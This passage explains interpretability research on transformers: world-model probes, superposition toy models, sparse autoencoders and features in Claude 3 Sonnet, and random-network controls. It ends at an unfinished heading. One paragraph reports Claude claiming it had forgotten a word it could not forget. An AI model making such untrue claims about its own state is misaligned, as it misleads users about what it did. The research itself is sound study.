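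The same method reproduces part of the emotion results. On stories written with the prompt from Anthropic's study, which never named the emotion, it picked the right one from twelve options 41% to 51% of the time. Averaged word vectors can't reproduce the Tylenol test, in which only the dose changes, or the effects of steering.

Barenholtz's comparison shows that a high R² alone is not evidence of anything more than word associations. Llama 2 may still have a map. A text-trained model has only word statistics to learn from, so any map in it must come from them in some way.

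### Consistent worlds, or many local rules?

A model can play legally and pass probing tests without having a consistent picture of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Connect-4 to show why legal play is a weak test. Players drop discs into seven columns, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that chooses at random and keeps no record of the board will almost always make a legal move.

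Their own test compares different histories that lead to the same state. If two routes end at the same intersection, the same continuations must be possible after both. A model fails if it accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, using shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, or random walks. They also replaced some of each model's turns with other legal ones to simulate detours, and checked whether the model still reached the destination by real streets.

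| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Same-state test | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded. All three models score very well in the first two columns, but the first two models fail almost completely when they have to recover from a detour. The researchers drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

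The table counts a turn as accepted if the model gives it a probability of at least 1%, and the same-state scores depend heavily on this threshold. At a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk model scores 99%, but it then misses most of the continuations that should distinguish different places. The network's design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi benchmark with 48 narrow layers instead of the 12 wider ones in the smaller original model, and the added depth improved performance substantially. Tracking a position takes many sequential steps, and a deeper transformer can perform more of them.

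On the same-state test, the Othello-GPT network trained on synthetic games scored 98% and the one trained on human games scored 0%. With random detours on 10% of moves, 97% of the synthetic-game network's games remained legal, compared with 5% of the human-game network's. The probes had shown a much smaller difference between the two. Networks trained on random games or random walks probably handle detours better because their training data include many situations that a good player or driver would avoid.

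In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model draws on the hidden state when it learns a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which follows from the masses and the distance by Newton's law. A program that searches for formulas to fit the model's predictions found a different one for each sample of solar systems. One of them made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance.

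For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label, fine-tuned models on small sets of labeled games, and tested them on other games. A score of 1 would mean that a model always gave the same label to move lists that led to the same board. The transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.703, no better than one that started from random weights, which scored 0.708. Pretraining raised this score for four other architectures, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. They were most likely to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to write out the board, the boards they wrote often had wrong squares but exactly the right set of legal moves.

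This seems to conflict with the editing experiments, in which changing a single square correctly changed the predicted moves. The two results can both be true if the network computes the board in its middle layers and keeps mainly the legal moves by the end. In Li and colleagues' network, the better probes' error rate rose from 1.7% after the seventh layer to 4.6% after the eighth. Fine-tuning on a few examples may rely mostly on the information left in the last layers.

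The network may also compute the board piecemeal. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues, which Vafa and colleagues cite, describes Othello-GPT's computations as a "bag of heuristics". One heuristic might be that if the opponent has just played a particular square and a certain neighbor is filled, a third square probably changed hands. Thousands of such heuristics could produce a nearly perfect board in ordinary games, so an accurate board inside the network doesn't prove that it has learned the general rule for flipping discs.

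### Walkers on a grid

In Othello it is hard to say exactly what an ideal predictor would need to store. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a world small enough to calculate this. A walker starts at the center of a grid and moves left, right, up or down for 20 steps. In the simplest version it must end where it began, and all paths that do so are equally likely. Small transformers are given up to the first seven moves and predict the next.

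The order of the past moves doesn't matter here, only the walker's position (x, y) and the number of steps left, τ. Write u = x + y and v = x − y. Every move changes both u and v by +1 or −1, and its probability is

$$P = \tfrac14\left(1 - \tfrac{u}{\tau}\,\Delta u\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{v}{\tau}\,\Delta v\right)$$

A walker that has gone right five times is at (5, 0) with 15 steps remaining, so u and v are both 5. A move left lowers both by 1, so its probability is ¼ × 4/3 × 4/3 = 4/9. Moves up and down each have probability 2/9, and another move right has probability 1/9.

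The trained transformers predicted the walker's next move as well as is mathematically possible. After the attention part of the first layer, the walker's position divided by the time, (x/t, y/t), and a measure of the time itself accounted for 86% to 99% of the variance in the residual stream. Later layers turned these three numbers into the probabilities of the next move.

Attention finds the position by averaging all past moves with about equal weight. The vectors it writes for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down. After right, right, up, the average is (2/3, 1/3), which is the position (2, 1) divided by three steps. The networks used the same method when the walker had two possible endpoints or had to avoid obstacles, and their activations after attention were very similar across most versions of the task. The activations after the MLP were much less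 alike, because each network was computing the probabilities for its own version.

The first stage holds more information than the next prediction requires. In the version with obstacles, three squares have exactly the same probabilities for the next move but different futures after that, and the networks still represented them differently. This distinction helps only with later predictions. The study attributes the extra detail to the architecture, since attention can compute the whole position in one step that takes little compute.

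LSTMs and similar recurrent networks learned the task equally well, and probes could read the position from them too, but the position was mixed with other information instead of forming a separate stage. The best possible predictions were the same for both kinds of network, so the task alone doesn't determine how clearly a network separates the position from other information.

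## Splitting a one-layer transformer into features

The studies of sentiment, emotion and board positions each began with a concept the researchers had chosen. Examining neurons one at a time often fails to show what else a model represents, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. In an image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

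*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues as the earliest mention of such neurons that its authors could find in machine learning research. Geoffrey Hinton had discussed the possibility in 1981. Neuroscientists usually call the same property mixed selectivity.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Such a layer doesn't have enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so some neurons must respond to several. The feature directions also can't all be at right angles to one another, so they interfere.

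But a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with two neurons and two features, each stored in its own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so rotating them back separates the features perfectly. Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons, because random starting weights may push several features toward the same neuron, and training may leave them there even if other neurons are free.

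Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemantic neurons when they tried to train models whose neurons were rarely active together. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. Training for next-token prediction can favor a polysemantic neuron because it lowers the average loss. Suppose a text is always in one of four equally common contexts, A, B, C or D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only in context A, the model predicts perfectly there but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is 1 bit.

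### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network receives a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The researchers generated the feature values themselves, so they knew what the network had to store. Each feature was zero most of the time.

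With three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, so an active feature with a value of 1 interferes with the others by adding −0.5 to each of their readings. If every feature is either off (0) or on (1), and b is zero, the network recovers the following values.

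| Features on | Stored vector h | Projections onto the three directions | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, the ReLU removes the interference and the output is exactly right. When two are on, the network recovers each at half strength, for a total squared error of 0.5. When all three are on, they cancel out and the squared error is 3. The stored vector is then the same as when all three are off, so no method of reading it could distinguish the two cases.

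Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are on with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so the average error is

$$0.5 \times 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

The alternative is to store two features at right angles, drop the third, and always guess its average value p, which gives an error of p(1 − p). If each feature is on 1% of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.0099, about 65 times as large. If each is on half the time, the triangle's error is larger, at 0.56 compared with 0.25. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. Interference adds little error when features are rarely on together, because both terms in the triangle's error come from cases where at least two features are on at once.

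The ReLU is essential because without it, the readings of −0.5 would remain even with only one feature on. Elhage and colleagues note that a linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. They also trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active and varied in importance, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. It stored all five in a pentagon when they were rare and equally important.

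Shi and colleagues explain that, for a fixed number of features active at once, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. But for a single linear readout to work for every combination of k active features, the width must grow nearly with the square of k.

### Signs of superposition in Pythia

The toy networks show that superposition can arise in training, but their features were put in by hand. Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in the Pythia language models. They used probes limited to a few neurons, the same method that had found single neurons for Python code. For each of 21 compound expressions, such as "social security" and "prime factors", they searched for neurons that respond to the whole expression but not to either word without the other. The model receives each expression as separate tokens, so it has to compute the combined meaning.

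Many neurons that seemed to distinguish an expression almost perfectly from its parts responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a larger body of text. One neuron, found using the phrase "prime factors", was most active on German words beginning with "Schönhe", which made up 16 of its top 20 examples in 10 billion tokens. A label based on those examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

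For "social security", the researchers found three such neurons in the same layer. Each also responded to many other things, but these mostly differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Word pairs suit this kind of storage because only one pair can end at any given token. Their features are therefore never on together, which is the case where the triangle makes no errors. Pythia's early layers also had larger input weights and more strongly negative biases than later ones, a combination the researchers expected from superposition.

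Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because 21 expressions are far fewer than the neurons in a layer. To show superposition directly, researchers would have to recover more features than there are dimensions. In 2026, some researchers argued that superposition had been overstated.

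The same study also found neurons that seemed to have a single meaning, most of which responded to the context of a whole passage. One was active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Setting a neuron for French to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and hardly affected the loss on other languages. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, the loss on French rose by only 0.2%. The researchers warn that they can't prove such a neuron has only one meaning, since it might also respond to something too rare to show up in their samples.

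### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe needs labels, so Gurnee and colleagues could find only the languages and expressions they had listed. But if every activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a long list, researchers can try to work out the whole list from many activations, without knowing what any direction means. This is called dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder is a simple way to do this. It is a second, smaller network trained after the language model is finished.

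The autoencoder takes an activation x from the language model, computes a list of feature activations f, and uses them to build a reconstruction x′:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad x' = W_d f + b_d$$

The first half is the encoder. Each row of W_e is a direction used to detect one feature, and b_e shifts the projection onto that direction. If a feature's entry in b_e is negative, the feature becomes active only when its projection exceeds a threshold, which filters out weak interference. The ReLU sets everything below the threshold to exactly zero.

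The second half is the decoder. Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction, and these columns make up the dictionary. The vector b_d is a baseline that the decoder adds every time. Bricken and colleagues also subtracted it from x before encoding. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to minimize

$$L = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

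The first term measures how much of the activation the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The second is an L1 penalty, the same kind that gave most of the LSTM's units zero weight in OpenAI's sentiment classifier. Here it applies to the feature activations, so the autoencoder reconstructs each x from only a few features. Without it, an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could copy its input in many ways, most of them meaningless. The columns of W_d must have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

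In a small example, the triangle's three directions form the dictionary and are both the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d. Each entry of b_e is −0.1, b_d is zero and λ is 0.2. The activation x = (2, 0.1) has projections 2, −0.91 and −1.09 onto the three directions. Adding the bias gives 1.9, −1.01 and −1.19, and the ReLU leaves f = (1.9, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the first direction by 1.9 to get x′ = (1.9, 0). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, so the loss is 0.40.

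Setting f = (2.06, 0.12, 0) gives a perfect reconstruction, but its loss is about 0.43, because the second feature adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. The autoencoder therefore treats the small 0.1 as noise. As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the first feature from 2 to 1.9.

Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger methods of dictionary learning but chose the autoencoder, partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't access, whereas the autoencoder's encoder is built much like one of the model's own layers.

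### From 512 neurons to thousands of features

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. They then trained sparse autoencoders, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors. They mostly analyzed one dictionary of 4,096 features, eight per neuron. Of these, 168 were never active in 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million, so the researchers left them out.

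The researchers trained the autoencoder without specifying which features it should learn. After training, they worked out what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it.

To compare features with neurons, one of the authors rated both without knowing which was which. He formed a hypothesis about each and gave it up to 14 points for how confident and specific it was and how well it fitted the examples and the effect on the output. The examples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because polysemantic neurons can seem to have a single meaning if one sees only their strongest activations. He rated 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't form any hypothesis for a typical neuron. The difference is large, but it comes from only one author's ratings.

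For a larger comparison, Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used it to judge which tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% of the time for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

To test whether the method would find good features even in a model that had learned nothing, the researchers also shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the rest made little sense. When Claude predicted where features would be active, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than those from the trained model, because "active on the word 'file'" is easy to explain and check. So a good automated score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. The features' effects on the output are better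 evidence, and Claude's judgments of these were no better than chance for the shuffled model.

### The Arabic script feature

One feature responds to text in Arabic script, including Persian and Urdu. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. Among the activating tokens, the share in Arabic script rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. Weak activations are therefore much less specific, but they also affect the output less.

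The feature doesn't respond to all Arabic. For example, it misses the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature responds instead. The first feature's activation correlated at 0.74 with a simple measure of whether the text is in Arabic script.

Someone studying individual neurons would have seen little sign of the Arabic feature. Only one of the 512 neurons had a single Arabic example among the 20 that activated it most. The feature's direction draws on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activation follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Languages can share neurons with little interference because a passage is rarely in two languages.

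To test whether the transformer uses the feature, the researchers ablated it, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also steered the model by holding the feature at its highest observed value. Given the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally follow with more numbers, the model produced Arabic script. The autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct activations, without information about the model's output, so these effects independently show that the feature is more than a pattern in the data.

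A second transformer, trained on the same text from different random weights, had a very similar Arabic feature. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

The two Arabic features' effects on the output agreed less well, with a correlation of only 0.23 over the vocabulary. Both raised the probability of Arabic characters, but each also had many small effects on unrelated tokens, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to interference. Such effects make it hard to read a model's mechanisms directly from its weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a later note from Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these effects a central issue for explaining a model's circuits in general and not just its behavior on one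 example.

### When one feature becomes three

A larger dictionary can divide one feature into several, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. For example, the dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three features, one responds mainly to letters in base64 and another to digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token because the tokenizer merges two digits in a row into a single token, so a token with one digit can't be followed by a token that starts with another. The third feature puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary readable text, a pattern they would probably not have thought to train a probe for.

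Other words split much further. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for "the" in different contexts. Fewer features would be needed if one represented "the", another represented physics, and the model combined them. The L1 penalty may discourage this, since it favors one active feature over two. The transformer may also store the combinations itself. Just adding the effects of "the" and "physics" would raise the probability of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics, whereas a dedicated feature can pick out the nouns that follow "the" in physics texts.

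Splitting makes it unclear what the true features of a model are, or whether there is a fixed number of them. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary may summarize a larger set of features by grouping similar ones together. They had expected features to spread out evenly, as in the toy models, but found clusters of features that often had similar effects on the output. Some clusters may be pieces of a continuous curve or surface, which a dictionary of separate directions could keep dividing indefinitely.

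To test how much of the MLP's work the features capture, "Towards Monosemanticity" replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This preserved 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides, and the largest dictionary preserved up to 94.5%. These figures probably overstate how much the features capture, because the comparison is with removing the whole MLP, which does unusual damage. In informal tests, a transformer trained from the start with a much smaller MLP reached similar percentages.

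### The same method on Pythia

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, developed the method in parallel. Both groups drew on an earlier report by Sharkey and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual stream of two multi-layer Pythia models. Their autoencoder used the same directions for encoding and decoding, as in the numerical example.

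One of their features is active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the predicted probability that "s" comes next. Other features are active on the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". The researchers also used features to change how the model completed "Alice gave a snack to", where the right name depends on the earlier text. This took fewer and smaller edits than using principal components.

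In the early layers, their features scored clearly higher in the automated ratings than neurons, random directions and other standard decompositions. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. The reconstructions also lost a lot of information. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of the smaller model with its reconstruction raised the model's loss from about 4.6 to 5.3 bits per token.

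Neither study showed how well the method would work on a model like Claude. Bricken and colleagues found features for DNA sequences, legal boilerplate and countries, but nothing clearly like the emotion neurons that others had reported in a model trained on images and text. A larger model presumably has many more features, some very rare. An autoencoder that learned 100 features per neuron for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would need about 20 billion weights. Bricken and colleagues thought that training it might take more compute than training the language model.

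## Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the tests they face

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported millions of features that Anthropic had found by applying dictionary learning to Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized commercial model at the time. Many were far more abstract than the Arabic-script and base64 features of the one-layer transformer. Other researchers have since found that some standard signs of a good dictionary also appear when the language model has learned nothing, or when parts of the dictionary are random. Claude's features therefore need better evidence than those signs, and such evidence exists for some of them.

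### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders of different sizes on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also sums the outputs of all the earlier layers, so a feature that several layers produce together can appear there whole. They called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

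| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Some of the dead features may activate only very rarely, since 10 million tokens is a small sample for a dictionary of this size. But Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce their number.

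Before the largest run, Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller autoencoders and found that the loss fell predictably as they used more compute. From this they could work out how to divide their compute between more features and longer training, but not whether the features were right. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and they describe it as only a proxy for their goal of finding features that people can understand.

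Claude 3 Sonnet had gone through post-training, but the autoencoders were trained on text similar to its pretraining data, with no images or assistant-format conversations. The method also works on the model before post-training, according to a footnote.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the passages that activate it most strongly mention the bridge, but it also responds more weakly to similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and tourist attractions. To test this on more text, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clear match). Opus gave the strong activations high ratings and the weak ones lower ratings. The Arabic feature in the one-layer transformer also matched its concept better at strong activations than at weak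 ones.

These ratings show that the bridge is present when the feature is strongly active. It is harder to show that the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up, because nobody has an unbiased collection of texts about a concept. As a basic check, the researchers gave Claude the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

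The feature was also active on images of the bridge. The autoencoder was trained only on text, so it could not have learned to connect pictures with the name. That connection must already have been present in Claude's activations.

To test whether Claude uses the feature, the researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its observed maximum during a conversation. Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. As with the Arabic feature, this evidence doesn't depend on which texts activate the feature. It shows that later layers respond to this direction, but because ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, it doesn't show how much the direction matters at ordinary strength.

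### Errors, addition and a word Claude couldn't forget

The smallest dictionary also had a feature for errors in computer code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English walking directions. It also responded to other mistakes, such as dividing by zero. When Templeton and colleagues gave Claude correct code and held the feature at a high value, Claude predicted an error message. When they gave it faulty code and held the feature at a strongly negative value, it predicted the result the code would have given without the bug. Such a feature is useful for predicting the next token, because running faulty code usually produces an error message.

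Another feature was active on functions that perform addition. In one test, a function named "bar" activated the feature if its definition added two numbers, but not if it multiplied them. The feature was also active when "bar" called a second function that did the adding. A detector for particular words could not do this, because the name "bar" is arbitrary. When the feature was held at five times its maximum activation, Claude gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

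Features can also reveal intermediate steps. Given the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Claude must infer an emotion from a remark that doesn't name one. The researchers removed each active feature in turn and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two features with the largest effect were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Features for the word "alone" and for the "be" in "want to be" were among the most strongly active but had less effect. The strength of a feature's activity is therefore a poor guide to how much the prediction depends on it.

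Dictionaries can also reveal features that nobody thought to look for. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it said it had done so, although it can't remove a word from the text it is processing. A feature for inner conflict was among those active just before this reply. Holding that feature at twice its maximum activation led Claude to reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. This is a single example, but a researcher would have had to think of inner conflict before building a probe for it.

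The dictionary also had a feature for dialogue and assistants, which was active in many chats even though the autoencoder had not trained on any in that format. When researchers set this feature to a negative value, Claude answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a person. This fits Anthropic's later account of emotion, in which the assistant draws on concepts the model learned from text written by people.

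Few of Claude's features correspond to single neurons. The researchers compared a random sample of features with every neuron in the earlier layers, and 82% of the sampled features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron.

### Rare concepts without features

Claude can list the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. To find out which concepts get a feature, Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common names nearly always had a feature and rare ones often didn't.

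How often a concept had to appear to get its own feature depended on the size of the dictionary. A concept had about an even chance when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, or roughly one mention per 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features, over 80 times as many. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding every feature in every layer would take more compute than training Claude.

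A concept without its own feature may still be in the autoencoder's reconstruction, represented by a combination of features. For example, one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. It is unclear whether a concept's rarity affects Claude or only the autoencoder, because their training text was very similar.

An experiment without any language model shows that the autoencoder alone can produce this pattern. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly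 all the directions they found were among the most frequently active.

When all directions were equally frequent, the same three types recovered almost none of the true features, although they still captured about 67% of the variance. The fourth, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active on each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The artificial data leave out the correlations between real features, so these percentages don't apply to Claude. But they show that an autoencoder can reconstruct most of the variance while missing nearly all the true features.

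In 2024, OpenAI also trained a large dictionary on GPT-4. Outside researchers could test the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, an open collection that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models.

### Features from networks that had learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models with random weights, though some copies kept the trained embeddings.

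A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, the researchers showed the model passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether those tokens activate the feature. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks scored about equally well. The autoencoders' reconstructions were often similarly accurate.

Single-token features help explain these scores, as they did in the shuffled one-layer transformer. One such feature, from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, was active on the word "papers" whether the text was about abrasive papers, academic papers or a vehicle's papers.

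Even a random embedding gives each token the same vector every time it appears. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few vectors from a long list. If D contains those vectors as columns and z gives the amount of each, then x = Dz. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The random layer changes the vectors from D to WD but leaves the amounts z the same, so the output is still a sum of a few vectors from a long list. If "papers" had its own direction before the layer, it still has one afterwards. The other parts of a transformer complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with a ReLU also preserved such structure and sometimes made it more pronounced.

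They also ran a trained Pythia model with a fresh random vector for each occurrence of a token, so "papers" had a different vector each time it appeared. The description scores then fell almost to chance. The features depend on a token having the same vector from one passage to the next, which is also the case in a random network with fixed embeddings.

Trained and random networks differed clearly in a way the scores did not show. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but mostly stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

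So the doubts about the one-layer transformer's automated scores also apply to larger models. They weaken one comparison in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which 100 random features scored better than 100 random neurons. Features may well be easier to describe than neurons, but that doesn't show that Claude learned them.

As Heap and colleagues say, the result doesn't show that a network learns nothing from prediction. Nothing would lead a random network to give the Greek and Chinese names of a bridge a common direction, or to mark an arbitrary function name as one that performs addition. Steering a random network isn't useful either, because its output is already nonsense. The best evidence for learned features in Claude therefore comes from tests that change the tokens but keep the meaning, and from the features' effects on the output. Researchers picked the features for most of those tests,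 so the results don't show what share of the 12 million live features would pass.

### A dead salmon in the scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas in its brain that appeared to respond, because the analysis tested a huge number of locations without correcting for how many would look significant by chance.

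*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem in several forms. Probes, autoencoders and even methods based on interventions can all return plausible explanations of random networks. The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on many randomized copies of the network and compare the scores. With B copies, the test calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the real network}}{B + 1}$$

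If none of 100 copies matches the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 of them do, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the result could easily have come from a random network.

The paper applies this test to sentiment in BERT, an older Google model that learned to fill in missing words. Linear probes classified 1,000 film-review sentences much better than chance at every layer. But their accuracy was not significantly higher than for 100 randomized copies of BERT at any layer, although the gap grew in later layers. Probes can do well on randomized copies because averaging a sentence's activations preserves much of the information about which words it contains, and a word like "wonderful" is a good clue to sentiment.

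This is a serious concern for studies that report only a probe's accuracy. It matters less for the sentiment direction in Pythia, because removing that direction made the model's own answers much less accurate. A random network can't classify reviews, so removing a direction couldn't make it worse at the task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also repeats Gurnee and Tegmark's geography test on the smaller Pythia-160m, this time with randomized copies that kept their trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of about 0.45. The random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and it was clearly higher in the trained model by the end of the network. Most of the geography that a linear probe can read from this small model is therefore present in its word vectors, which agrees with Barenholtz's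 results.

Those word vectors also come from next-token prediction, however, so a control that keeps them can show only what the later layers add, not how much the model has learned overall.

| Control | What it preserves | What a better result on the real model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | which tokens appear in the text | training contributed something |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | the tokens and their learned vectors | the layers add something to the word vectors |
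| Partly trained model | everything learned up to that point | later training contributed something |
| Shuffled labels | the real activations | the probe did more than fit noise |

It makes sense to use the first two controls together, though not in place of an intervention, to find out how much of a result comes from prediction. The gap between a fully random network and one with trained embeddings shows what the word vectors contribute, and the gap between the second network and the real one shows what the layers add.

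Randomized copies also can't show which of several explanations is correct. The paper gives an example of a network that copies an input bit to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The network still works perfectly without B, so one could conclude that it computes its answer through A, but it works just as well without A, so one could also conclude that it uses B. Setting each separately to 0 or 1 shows that both affect the output. Large networks contain many such duplicates, so a successful ablation test may identify only one of several explanations that fit equally well.

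### A trained network with a partly random dictionary

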